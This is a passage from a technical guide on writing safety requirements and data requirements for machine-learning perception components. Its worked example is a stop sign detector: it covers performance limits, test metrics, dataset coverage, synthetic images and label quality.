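Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, tried to allow for runs of errors in a lane detector. The probability of their system leaving its safe area must be below 10^-8 per hour, and its estimate of the car's position in the lane must not be off by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. Using a model of persistent failures, they derived a minimum accuracy of 97.3%. They then set the requirement at 88.9%, which permits about four times as many errors, on the grounds that other parts of the architecture and the test results make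 up for the difference. They leave the full derivation to a later paper, so readers cannot trace the most important step from the hazard to the final number.

### Two readings of the false detection limit

The table above gives SR2 as Paterson and colleagues intend it. In Hawkins's wording, where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". An engineer may read the 99% as the required probability of making no false detection, which agrees with the table. But the sentence can equally mean that the probability of a false detection must not exceed 99%. A detector that reported a nonexistent stop sign in 98 of 100 frames would then pass. A developer might also take "probability" to mean the confidence score the model gives each detection, and count only false detections with a score above 0.99.

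Even the sensible reading gives a weak limit. At ten frames a second, 1% per frame means a false detection every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour. A car that braked each time would be undrivable, so SR2 relies on the decision software to ignore isolated detections. If that software requires three detections in five frames, the car will rarely brake for random errors, but it could easily brake for a picture of a stop sign on an advertising board, which may fool the detector in every frame.

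The limit should apply to needless braking, because that is the hazard. How long a false detection lasts also matters. In the German motorway data that Oboril and colleagues used, a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it caused emergency braking for more than a second. At 130 kilometres per hour, one second of braking led to a severe collision only if the car behind was less than 20 metres away. A limit for towns, where people drive closer together but more slowly, would need its own analysis.

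### What average precision hides

A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score, and the developers choose the score above which a box counts as a detection. This threshold sets the trade-off between precision and recall. Average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all classes, so mAP equals average precision when stop signs are the only class.

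Hawkins uses mAP because it reflects missed signs, false detections and box positions together, and asks the developers to justify that 0.90 is enough to satisfy SR1, SR2 and SR3. They can't justify it for SR1, because a detector can pass MLR1 without being able to reach the 95% in SR1. For example, a detector might find the sign in 92% of the frames with no false detections and miss it in the other 8% at any threshold. Its precision stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.92, where the curve ends, so the area under the curve is 0.92 and the detector passes MLR1.

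A high mAP guarantees little about how the product will perform, because mAP is calculated over many confidence thresholds and the product runs at only one. A detector with an mAP of 0.98 can still miss half the signs if its threshold is too high.

The mix of test images also changes the score. Suppose a detector finds 95% of stop signs and makes a false detection in 1% of the frames without a stop sign. On a test set where half the frames show a stop sign, its precision is 99%. On a road where one frame in 100 shows a stop sign, the same detector's precision is 49%. It could therefore meet MLR1 in one case and fail it in the other, even though its result under SR2 would be the same in both.

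Position causes a different problem. Developers judge a box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover. MLR1 doesn't specify how high the IoU must be for a box to count as correct. More importantly, IoU measures overlap in the picture, while SR3 concerns distance on the road. A stop sign 80 metres away may be only nine pixels wide. If the labelled box is nine by nine pixels, a predicted box of eight by eight pixels inside it has an IoU of 0.79, which most developers would consider good. But if the software estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place the sign ten metres too far away.

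Hawkins recognises that the project has to check this connection, but gets the direction of the check wrong. Hawkins proposes showing that an IoU too low for MLR1 also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. A safety argument needs to show the converse, that every sign placed more than 1.2 metres off also fails on IoU. The eight-pixel box is a counterexample because it passes on IoU but places the sign more than 1.2 metres off.

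The simplest remedy is to keep using mAP to compare candidate models during development, but not as an acceptance limit. Missed signs, false detections and position errors then each get a separate limit and are measured at the threshold the product will use.

### Turning "high fog" into a number

MLR2 lists rain and fog as none, low, medium or high, glare at angles up to 60 degrees, and ambient light as normal, bright or dark. The sign may be up to half hidden, and its damage may be severe. These features come from the known weaknesses of detectors and from discussions with people who know the roads. That is a sound start, but two testers could easily disagree about what "high" fog is. Specifying visibility in metres would settle this and expose a contradiction. If visibility is 60 metres, no camera can find a sign at 80 metres, so the car has to slow down or stay off the road.

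The project team also has to decide whether the limit applies to each condition or to the average across conditions. If a tenth of the frames are foggy, a detector that finds signs in 99% of clear frames and 60% of foggy ones reaches 95% overall. It can meet a limit on the average while missing signs in 40% of foggy frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues avoid this by attaching each performance requirement to named parts of the operational design domain, such as sunshine or rain, and adding parts until they cover everything that affects the model.

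In Hawkins's example, the chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.9 only up to a haze level of 0.5, on a scale for artificially altered images. Whether this meets MLR2 depends on how much real fog the 0.5 represents. If it represents less than "high" fog, the developers have to report the shortfall to the vehicle's engineers rather than quietly lower the required 0.90. The engineers can then add another sensor or restrict driving in fog.

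### Per frame, per object or per journey

The unit of a requirement should normally be the smallest event that is dangerous by itself. For stop sign detection, this is a whole encounter with the sign, since the car can safely miss the sign in many frames. A medical program that judges a scan once and then discards it cannot correct a mistake, so a limit per image is appropriate.

| Unit | Good for | Main weakness |
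|---|---|---|
| Frame | Comparing candidates, and systems that act on a single image | Ignores whether misses come in runs |
| Object or encounter | Accepting the component | Needs many different objects in the test |
| Journey, mile or hour | The system's risk target, and needless braking | Depends on traffic and other parts of the car |

Most projects need all three. The system team sets the target per mile, converts it into a limit per sign and gives the developers a rate per frame to work towards. If test results for the rate per frame and the limit per sign conflict, the limit per sign should take precedence.

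A per-sign limit makes sense only if the component includes the rule that turns single detections into a confirmed sign. Pai treats this rule, six in 12, as part of the component. A supplier that delivers only the detector can't promise a per-sign limit on its own, so the vehicle's engineers have to supply the rule.

The rule affects the model's target considerably. An earlier assessment of the same aircraft system accepted a rule of five detections in 12 images and a miss rate of 19% per image. By Pai's formula, that combination fails about 4 times in 10,000, twice as often as the limit allows. Requiring fewer detections permits a higher miss rate but lets more false alarms through, and Pai's derivation doesn't yet cover them.

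Someone also has to define what counts as a miss. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lists the choices, including whether to count single frames or whole tracks and whether a harmless gap in the middle of a track counts. It also warns that if testers compare a result with the scene at the moment the camera took the picture, a detector that takes half a second scores as well as an instant one. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels almost seven metres in that time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) similarly criticises the usual measures for image classifiers because they judge each frame separately. They don't flag an inconsistency when the same person is labelled a cyclist in one frame and a pedestrian two frames later.

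A project may still choose the stricter unit because it's simpler. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same stopped car and tracker, but treats a single missed frame in the relevant part of the picture as hazardous. This requirement doesn't rely on the tracker's memory, so it stays valid if somebody replaces the tracker, but few detectors will meet it.

For the stop sign detector, a better set of requirements might look like this. The new limits continue the invented example.

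| Original | Possible replacement |
|---|---|
| SR1 | At speeds up to 30 miles per hour, confirm at least 999 of 1,000 different stop signs before the car is 45 metres away |
| SR2 | Cause at most one needless braking per 10,000 miles |
| SR3 | Place 99% of confirmed signs within 1.2 metres of their true position, measured on the road |
| MLR1 | Meet the three limits above at the threshold fixed for release |
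| MLR2 | Meet them separately at each listed level, with fog given as visibility in metres |

Shahbeigi and colleagues offer a template that helps to find gaps in such sentences. It has places for the context, the condition, the measure, the limit, the number of inputs over which to judge it, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. SR1 leaves the last two blank. (How many signs a test needs to support "999 of 1,000" is a matter for the section on testing the trained model.)

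### What the rest of the system changes

The same detector can be good enough in one car and unacceptable in another. In Pai's system, the pilot is also looking for the signs, so the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor, which permits a fairly loose target of one failure per 1,000 flight hours. But the detection runs through a single chain of camera, model and software, where any fault stops the whole chain. Pai notes that such a design needs stricter targets for its parts than one with redundancy.

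Suppose the car also has a map that contains 99% of all stop signs. If the map's gaps are unrelated to the camera's misses, the camera can miss one sign in 100 and the car will still miss only one in 10,000, which would loosen the detector's target a hundredfold. But the two may well be related, because a temporary sign at roadworks isn't on the map and may also look unusual, stand in an odd place or be dirty. If half the signs that the camera misses are also absent from the map, the car misses one sign in 200. A team that wants to loosen a component's target because it has a backup should therefore measure how well the backup works on the cases that the component misses.

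The target can also be looser if a failure is dangerous only part of the time. Oboril and colleagues estimated that cars on German motorways spend about 20% of their time in situations where failing to detect the car in front could cause a severe crash. A target of one such crash per million hours would then allow one severe miss per 200,000 hours. Human drivers on those motorways have a severe accident about every 130,000 hours. The 20% figure is based on human driving, so it would be different for an automated car that keeps a longer distance. The calculation also assumes that misses are equally likely in dangerous and safe situations, which may not be true in heavy spray behind a lorry.

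The specification should record any such credit as an assumption with an owner. If the map supplier later cuts its coverage to 90%, that owner has to know that the detector's miss rate is no longer acceptable.

### Requirements debt

In practice, many of these numbers are missing or out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025, most of them from car makers and their suppliers. Requirements debt is the backlog of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that builds up when a team carries on developing without fixing them. This saves time at first but leads to rework later.

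Several kinds of debt recur in the interviews:

- **Missing acceptance criteria.** A perception system gains a new ability, such as predicting where a cyclist will go, and everybody assumes that it must be accurate and fast. Nobody writes down how accurate or how fast.
- **Outdated thresholds.** A new camera has a different range or resolution, but the limits and test documents still describe the old one.
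- **A validation backlog.** Developers retrain and release models faster than others can check them against the requirements.
- **Deferred re-verification.** New computing hardware makes earlier evidence obsolete, and the team postpones the repeat tests.

A machine learning engineer interviewed for the study said that a model may get worse in one respect if an improvement elsewhere is more important. Another interviewee, a solution architect, described calculating accuracy for every scenario and taking the worst result. If the engineer's rule were applied to a safety limit, it would have the same weakness as an averaged index, because better performance in sunshine could offset more missed signs in fog.

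The study can't show how common or how harmful the debt is. It doesn't report how many of the 16 interviewees mentioned each problem, and it didn't count outdated requirements in real projects. The interviews were originally about changing requirements, and Saeeda and Abraham identified the debt afterwards in the answers. Still, the problems are plausible, and all of them would occur in the stop sign example.

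Saeeda and Abraham recommend a debt register, which lists the checks a team has postponed. For numbers derived from hazards, it also helps to store the whole calculation with the requirement, including speed, braking, frame rate, confirmation rule and map coverage. If the car's top speed rises from 30 to 40 miles per hour, comfortable braking takes the entire 80 metres, which leaves no frames for confirming the sign even though the detector works as well as before. An engineer could not detect this problem from the sentence "95% of frames within 80 metres" alone.

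## Specifying the content of training and test data

The limits for the stop sign detector mean little if its test pictures come from the wrong roads or only from sunny days, so the data need their own requirements. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys ways to show that a learned component is safe enough and names four properties a dataset should have. *Sufficiency of training data*, a University of York guidance page by the same three researchers, applies these properties to both training and verification data. Hawkins also uses them for the stop sign detector.

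ISO and its sister organisation IEC have a longer list in their ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. The two lists correspond only roughly:

| Property | Question about the stop sign data | Nearest characteristics in ISO/IEC 5259-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the pictures show the signs, roads and camera view that the car will meet? | Relevance, currentness, representativeness |
| Completeness | Do they include all the conditions in the operational design domain, and the combinations of them? | Representativeness, diversity |
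| Balance | How do the pictures divide among classes and other features? | Balance |
| Accuracy | Are the labels and measurements right? | Accuracy, precision |

(Accuracy is mostly a matter of labelling, which the next section covers.)

Most completeness measures in ISO/IEC 5259 only count missing values, as does the one Siebert and colleagues suggest. A buyer who wants night pictures should therefore ask for representativeness or, preferably, ask for night pictures explicitly. The standard also treats similarity, meaning too many near-identical samples, as a separate characteristic. None of the four properties covers similarity directly, although it matters for a dataset with thirty pictures of every sign.

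ISO/IEC (2025) divides the series on data quality for analytics and machine learning into vocabulary, measures, management requirements, guidance on training and evaluation data, governance and visualisation. Part 2, on measures, appeared in November 2024, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the same text published as a European standard. According to the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the acceptance criteria in a data quality requirement may be qualitative.

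Anyone who cites the standard still has to work out how to measure data quality. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* that practitioners hardly use the ISO measures because the standards don't specify how to implement them. Their software library implements 20 of the measures, but none for relevance, balance, diversity or representativeness. They classify the representativeness ratio as impossible to automate because an expert has to judge it.

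### German pictures for a British car

Relevance is the overlap between the dataset and what the component must do in its intended surroundings. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a dataset of German road signs, which would not be relevant for a system on British roads. Hawkins's example has this problem, since it pairs a British car with about 52,000 images of 43 sign classes from German roads. These numbers match the Bochum dataset from the first section so closely that the two datasets are almost certainly the same.

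Hawkins writes two relevance requirements. DR1 requires the images to be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's own camera. DR2 requires all road signs in the images to be ones found on UK roads, as defined by British regulations.

The check for DR1 was that the original camera has comparable performance and the same resolution. This is encouraging, but the requirement sets no limit for "sufficiently", and the check omits the camera's position on the vehicle, which Hawkins includes in the requirement. A better check would be to mount both cameras on one car, drive past 200 signs and compare how many signs the same model misses with each camera. The requirement could then set a maximum for the difference.

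For DR2, the team searched the data for signs that don't apply in Britain and removed them. This satisfies the requirement as written, but DR2 only restricts what the dataset may contain, so a dataset of only stop signs would also pass. Removing the German signs for 80, 100 and 120 kilometres per hour does not add any British 40 signs. DR2 therefore also needs to list the British signs that must be present and how many physical examples of each are required.

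DR2 also covers only the signs, but a detector has to find them in a whole street scene. German signs usually stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left. A relevance requirement for a detector should cover country, side of the road, road type, camera, mounting height and years of recording. The simplest measure is the share of images that meet every criterion.

For features that vary, such as the mix of town and country roads, the team needs a reference for comparison. *Data Quality Assessment* (2024) notes that summary statistics are often enough, so a complete reference dataset is not needed. Published traffic figures might therefore work.

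### Conditions that occur together

Completeness concerns how the samples are spread over the possible inputs. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish inputs the model will meet in normal use, such as pictures taken with a fly on the camera lens, from those caused by faults elsewhere in the system, such as a cracked lens, and those an attacker might create. The specification should state which of these the data must cover. For example, if the camera's self-test blocks pictures from a cracked lens, the detector's developers may not need such pictures in the data.

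Hawkins's DR5 requires samples for "each viable combination" of the six features from the last section: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. This is rightly much stronger than requiring every level of every feature. ETSI's *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a report from a European standards body for telecommunications, measures coverage as the share of required categories present in the data. Sales records from eight of ten regions, for example, have 80% coverage. The six features have 21 levels in all, and four well-chosen pictures could show them all, which would give the stop sign data 100% coverage by this measure.

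Missing combinations are dangerous because a model can learn a correlation that exists only in the dataset. Ashmore and colleagues mention animal pictures in which the background correlates with the species, so a model may learn to recognize the background instead of the animal.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on images from both scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without.

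Networks could tell almost perfectly which of the two institutions an image came from. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image would have scored 0.861, without checking any image for signs of the disease. When the team resampled the training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both institutions, the model did about as well at Indiana as on its own test images. The study used old images, but a hospital that bought the model because it scored 0.931 would have received a much worse tool than that score suggested.

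If all the foggy pictures of stop signs come from one road with new, clean signs, a good score in fog may depend on the signs being clean. A completeness requirement should therefore name the features and their levels, the combinations that must appear, and the minimum number of different physical signs for each combination. The measure of completeness is the share of required combinations that reach this minimum.

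To check DR5, the team mapped the features to the datasets and found too few samples with heavy rain. The published distribution covers only rain, fog and glare, not the other three features. If the images are from the Bochum dataset, the check should also have flagged ambient light, because the Bochum researchers recorded in daylight. Apart from occasional tunnels, there would be no samples for any combination that includes "dark", and these make up a third of all combinations.

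### More combinations than pictures

The levels of the six features give the 1,728 combinations mentioned earlier (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). Hawkins requires the features to be present for all 43 classes, which makes 1,728 × 43 = 74,304 cells to fill. The 52,000 images provide an average of 0.7 images per cell, including the fifth of them set aside for internal testing.

Actual coverage is worse because the Bochum images show only 1,728 physical signs, with thirty images of each. The number of combinations is also 1,728, but this is a coincidence. Rain and fog rarely change in the few seconds it takes to pass a sign. If each sign was filmed under only one combination, the dataset fills at most 2.3% of the cells. Filling every cell with ten different signs would require about 743,000 signs.

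DR5 taken literally is therefore out of reach, and a team has to decide what to give up.

The word "viable" in DR5 allows the team to drop impossible combinations. Ruling out sun glare in the dark and in high fog, for example, removes 648 combinations and leaves 1,080, or 46,440 cells across all classes. That is slightly fewer than the number of images, but still far too many to cover with the available physical signs. It's also easy to drop too much. If "glare" includes oncoming headlights, glare in the dark is ordinary on a winter evening. Each exclusion needs a written reason, and the team should search road recordings for counterexamples.

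Testers of ordinary software often require every pair of settings to occur together at least once, on the theory that most faults involve only one or two settings. For these six features, 25 well-chosen combinations cover all 183 pairs. Across 43 classes, that makes 1,075 cells, and a team could realistically fill each with several signs.

Covering every pair of conditions can still miss combinations of three or more. Experts in Hawkins's example singled out fog together with a partly hidden sign in low light as especially hard. Fog, obscuration and ambient light can combine in 36 ways, so a set of 25 cases must leave out at least 11 of them, possibly including the one the experts identified. The team should add such cases by hand. It's also unclear whether the theory about pairs applies to trained models, whose errors don't come from a programmer forgetting a case.

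**Weighting by risk.** The hypothetical requirement in the last section allows the car to miss one stop sign in 1,000. If 1% of stop signs appear in fog and darkness and the detector misses a tenth of those, those misses alone use up the whole allowance. A combination of conditions that accounts for one sign in 100,000 uses only 1% of the allowance, even if the detector misses every such sign. Data collection should therefore favour fog and darkness over the rarer combination.

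Leaving out many rare combinations can add up to a significant risk. If a thousand combinations each occur on one sign in 100,000, together they account for 1% of all signs, and a detector that failed on all of them would exceed the limit tenfold. The specification should therefore cap the combined share of the omitted combinations, and the team should assume the detector fails on all of them until tests show otherwise. Weighting by risk also requires estimates of how often each condition occurs, and these may be poor for combinations nobody has recorded.

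The most defensible choice for this detector is probably to combine all pairs for every class, the dangerous triples for stop signs, and extra signs wherever exposure and expected misses are high. A project that reports "all conditions covered" should also have to show the number of physical signs per cell.

### How far synthetic pictures can stand in

Hawkins fills the gaps with synthetic images. A simple mathematical model adds fog to real photographs, generative AI adds glare and rain, and people inspect a random sample of the AI-generated results. This is cheap and can fill many cells quickly. But altering photographs adds only new conditions to the dataset, since ten foggy versions of one photograph still show one sign against one background from one angle.

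Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, compare real recordings with simulated scenes and with images from generative models:

| | Real recordings | Simulation | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Limited | Poor |
| Coverage of rare events | Limited | Poor | Poor |
| Control over the content | Poor | Good | Good |
| Reproducibility | Poor | Good | Good |
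| Cost and scale | Poor | Good | Good |

Synthetic data is probably rated poorly for rare events because a simulator can produce any number of half-hidden signs in fog on request, but not the strange situations nobody has thought of, which real driving sometimes produces. Rare events are nonetheless a common reason for using synthetic data, and Reis and colleagues recommend it for generating critical scenarios.

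These marks are the team's qualitative judgement, not measurements. They are consistent with the view of Ashmore and colleagues, who in 2019 listed as an open problem how to show that synthetic data suits the real domain and not just a simulator's quirks. Ashmore and colleagues suggested generative adversarial networks for filling gaps, but Reis and colleagues note that these may produce too little variety and that diffusion models have largely replaced them. Reis and colleagues still conclude that real data are indispensable for training and validation.

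A project can measure the gap between real and synthetic images for its own detector wherever it has both. For example, it might have real photographs taken in medium rain and make synthetic ones by adding medium rain to dry photographs of similar signs. If the detector misses 4% of the signs in real rain and 1% in synthetic rain, the synthetic rain is too easy, and a good score in synthetic heavy rain is weak evidence that the detector works in real heavy rain. Hawkins's inspection of random samples can't replace this comparison, because an image may look convincing to a person and still lack whatever makes real rain hard for the network, such as drops on the lens.

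Synthetic images should be restricted less in training than in verification. If they make the model worse, a test on real images can reveal it. In verification, a miss on a realistic synthetic image is useful because it points to a weakness that testers can then look for on the road. A pass is much weaker evidence, particularly if the same generator also made training images, since the model may have learned how that generator renders rain. Hawkins allows altered images in the verification data where real ones are unobtainable. That is reasonable if results for real and synthetic images are reported separately and no claim about a condition relies on synthetic images unless someone has compared their difficulty with that of real ones.

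### Equal classes or the real mix

Balance concerns how samples are distributed among classes and other features. Ashmore and colleagues call it an internal view, because it can be checked by counting samples, without comparing them with real road conditions. DR4 requires an equal number of samples for every sign in the British regulations. In the example, the team merged warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife into one class because they were too rare, and used only some of the speed limit signs because there were too many.

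Merging the animal signs into one class does no harm if the car reacts the same way to all of them. But the data then no longer meet DR4 as written, because the number of samples is equal across merged classes, not across individual signs. The British signs that don't exist in Germany still have no samples.

Discarding images to make the classes equal in size would also remove 78% of the data. The smallest class the Bochum researchers would accept had nine signs, or 270 images, and cutting all 43 classes to that size would leave 11,610 images. Copying images of rare signs doesn't help much either, and according to Reis and colleagues it can make a model worse.

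DR4 also omits pictures without any sign, although needless braking is one of the two hazards. The training data need many pictures of advertising boards, red lorries and other things that might be mistaken for a stop sign. Ashmore and colleagues mention an extra "dustbin" class for such cases.

Sources disagree about whether balance is desirable. One argument for it is the Bochum LDA model's bias towards speed limits. The main argument against it is that it conflicts with representativeness, a conflict also noted in the *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute. However, *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) lists equal class sizes as one dimension of representativeness, so a contract that only requires "representative" data could mean either equal class sizes or real-world proportions.

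Balanced training data can also distort the model's confidence. Suppose half the training frames show a stop sign, but only one frame in 100 does on the road. A score of 90% that was accurate for the training data corresponds to a probability of about 8% on the road. Developers can correct for this by choosing the detection threshold on data with the same proportion of stop signs as the road, so it isn't a strong reason to avoid balanced training.

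Equally sized classes make little sense for verification data, and Hawkins advises against them. That leaves the mix found in operation or a mix with extra difficult cases. The operational mix gives a direct estimate of how often the car will miss a sign, but provides little information about rare conditions. If 1% of signs are in dark fog, a test with 2,000 signs contains about 20 such signs. A detector that misses 5% of signs in dark fog has a 36% chance of finding all 20.

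Hawkins adds images at the extremes of each condition. This exposes the weakness, but the plain average over the test set no longer estimates the miss rate on the road. Suppose a test has 1,000 signs in clear weather, of which the detector misses one, and 1,000 in dark fog, of which it misses 50. The plain average is 2.6% missed. If clear weather occurs 99% of the time and dark fog 1%, the weighted average is about 0.15%, or 1.5 signs in 1,000. This exceeds the limit of one in 1,000, but by far less than the plain average suggests.

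Collecting data by risk and weighting the results by exposure gives most of the benefits of both approaches, provided the exposure figures are sound. The data requirement should record these figures and their source. For training data, it is better to set a minimum number of different signs per class than to require equal numbers. A surplus of speed limit signs does little harm if the developers can choose how to sample from it.

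### Collecting what is missing

Even a careful plan omits something, such as dirt on the lens. Adding that to the six features, with three levels, would triple the number of combinations to 5,184. To find gaps before release, Ashmore and colleagues suggest making simple plots of each feature and searching for large empty regions in the data. After release, the vehicles can check for gaps during operation.

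Recording everything and sorting it later is wasteful, because ordinary driving fills most of the storage. Reis and colleagues propose that the vehicle select which data to keep as it drives. Some triggers use only the current data and activate when a sensor value crosses a threshold, a chosen kind of object appears, or the system behaves unexpectedly. Other triggers compare the new scene with the existing dataset and keep it if it is unusual or belongs to a group with few examples. The priorities for what to keep change as the dataset fills.

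For the stop sign detector, one trigger could be heavy rain near a stop sign on the map. Another could be a driver stopping at a mapped stop sign that the detector has not reported. The second is especially valuable because it finds signs the detector misses, whereas a trigger based on the detector's own reports would collect only signs it already recognises.

Pictures collected in this way are chosen for being unusual, so they can't show how often a condition occurs. The fleet should also keep a small random sample of ordinary driving to estimate that. Reis and colleagues describe a concept and leave the comparison of quality measures to future work, so it's unclear how much the method improves a detector for the same amount of recording.

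Data also go out of date. According to Reis and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, the road vehicle specification that Hawkins applies, lists ageing, reuse in a different system and bias as limits on a dataset's suitability. The Bochum videos are from 2010. The German stop signs in them may still look much the same, but the vehicles that block them from view have changed. A data requirement should therefore have a review date and an owner, who must add any newly found condition to the feature list, because adding a few pictures to the training set won't make the next test check for it.

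## Checking labels and keeping test data independent

A test can give a false result even if the dataset contains every required combination of fog, darkness and damage. Some labels may be wrong, or the model may have trained on pictures very similar to the test pictures.

### How labels go wrong

The people who label data, called annotators, often work several companies away from the engineers who use the labels. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. They found 18 types of annotation error, though many of these are really causes of errors. The table separates the two:

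| Group | Faults in the data | Faults in the process |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes, missing edge cases, too many pictures of common conditions, unsynchronised sensors | No feedback to annotators, neglected privacy rules |
| Accuracy | Wrong class, inaccurate box, wrong level of detail, systematic bias | Insufficient guidance |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators, mismatch between camera and lidar labels | Ambiguous instructions, annotators who don't know the purpose, poor hand-offs, little review, no common standards |

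Interviewees repeatedly described vague instructions. One project asked annotators to label "relevant" pedestrians without defining the word, and nobody knew whether a person on a scooter counted. Tools also cause errors. A list of classes from the United States had no entry for trams, and some annotators approved automatically generated labels without really checking them. Instructions also change as they pass from the car maker through its suppliers, so annotators may receive an incomplete version.

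The team's other paper from November 2025, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues), is about the labelling instructions. It lists five difficulties: edge cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency and limited resources. Some interviewees described cutting manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%, which left misclassifications among the unchecked labels. A data scientist said that repairing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly would have.

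Both papers draw on the same group of interviewees, so neither independently confirms the other. Neither measured how often any error occurs. The list of 18 also leaves out anything mentioned three times or fewer, which is a poor filter for safety because a rarely mentioned error can still be dangerous. Four practitioners reviewed the list and found it useful, one of them as a catalogue of failure modes.

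### Writing an annotation requirement

Hawkins gives one annotation requirement for the stop sign detector, DR3. Every box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. A box around the entire picture would therefore comply. DR3 doesn't cover missing boxes or wrong classes, and it doesn't limit the share of errors.

The team has to set a tolerance for the boxes based on how they will be used. As in the earlier example of the eight-pixel box, an error of one pixel shifts the estimated position of a sign 80 metres away by eight to ten metres, so no annotator can draw boxes accurately enough to check the 1.2-metre limit in SR3 at that distance. The team needs surveyed sign positions for that test.

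A fuller version of DR3 might contain these rules (the numbers are invented):

- Label every stop sign at least nine pixels wide that applies to the car's road, including temporary signs. Give reflections and pictures of signs on advertising boards their own labels.
- Draw each side of the box within one pixel of the sign's edge. Where something hides the edge, estimate it from the visible part and record how much is hidden.
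- Mark a doubtful case as "unsure" and pass it to two other annotators.
- In the verification data, at most one image in 1,000 may have a missing or wrong stop sign label.
- Store the version of the instructions, the annotator and the tool with each batch.

Even careful labelling instructions will need changes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They first asked annotators to mark every object. But the result depended on how hard each person searched for objects a few dozen pixels in size, so the team restricted the task to objects that people notice immediately. Other questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun, also came up only during the work.

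A project should test its labelling instructions on a few hundred pictures before having the rest labelled. When a rule changes, the team needs to know which version of the instructions each finished batch followed to decide which batches need relabelling. Saeeda and colleagues also recommend templates, worked examples of edge cases and an explanation of what the labels are for.

### Agreement between annotators

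A common check is to give the same pictures to two people and count how often they agree. For rare objects, the plain percentage is misleading. Suppose two annotators each look at 1,000 frames, each marks 30 of them (3%) as showing a stop sign, and they agree on 98% of the frames:

| | B marks a sign | B marks none |
|---|---|---|
| A marks a sign | 20 | 10 |
| A marks none | 10 | 960 |

Two people who marked 3% of the frames at random would already agree on 94.18% of them (0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97). Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance:

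kappa = (0.98 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.66

If each annotator had marked half the frames, 98% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.96. The lower kappa reflects a real problem. At least one annotator saw a sign in 40 frames, but they agreed on only 20 of those, and a contract that requires "98% agreement" would still accept this work.

People also misread kappa as the percentage of agreement. Saeeda and colleagues write that the kappa of 0.8 for their own interview coding corresponds to 80% agreement, which would be true only if chance agreement were zero.

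High agreement between annotators doesn't show that their labels are right. If the instructions wrongly tell annotators to skip half-hidden signs, they will all skip them and kappa will be high. Measuring agreement is most useful early on, for finding ambiguous rules.

### Auditing labels by random sample

An expert has to check a random sample of labels to estimate how many are wrong. Many projects check too few labels. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculate that if 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong, a sample of 100 gives an estimate of 5% plus or minus 4 percentage points. A sample of 200 narrows the margin to 2.75 points.

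A team that only has to accept or reject a batch of labels can use acceptance sampling, which manufacturers developed for checking deliveries of parts. In one plan for a batch of 1,000 labels, the expert checks 428 and accepts the batch if at most eight are wrong. With this plan, the expert rejects a batch with 1% wrong labels at most 1% of the time and accepts a batch with 3% wrong labels at most 10% of the time. Checking labels one at a time and stopping as soon as the result is clear can take half as much work as estimating the error rate.

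These plans are too weak to verify the limit of one image in 1,000 given above. Showing with 95% confidence that the labels meet this limit requires checking about 3,000 randomly chosen images and finding no errors. For a verification set of a few thousand images, having a second team label everything is simpler.

Hawkins checks a random sample of the labelled boxes, which can't reveal a sign that nobody labelled. The expert should instead sample whole images and search them for missing signs. Images are also a better sampling unit statistically, because errors within one image are often related. Stop signs need a separate sample if they are rare in the data.

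The expert should also label the image before seeing the existing label. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) compared annotators who saw a suggested class with annotators who didn't. The suggestion raised the share of votes for that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, but had no such effect for the street scenes in one dataset.

### What wrong test labels do to a result

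Suppose 2% of the labels in a test set of pictures are wrong. A perfect model would disagree with all of them, so it would appear to make errors in 2% of cases. The developers therefore can't use this test set to demonstrate an error rate below 1%, even if they add more pictures with the same share of wrong labels.

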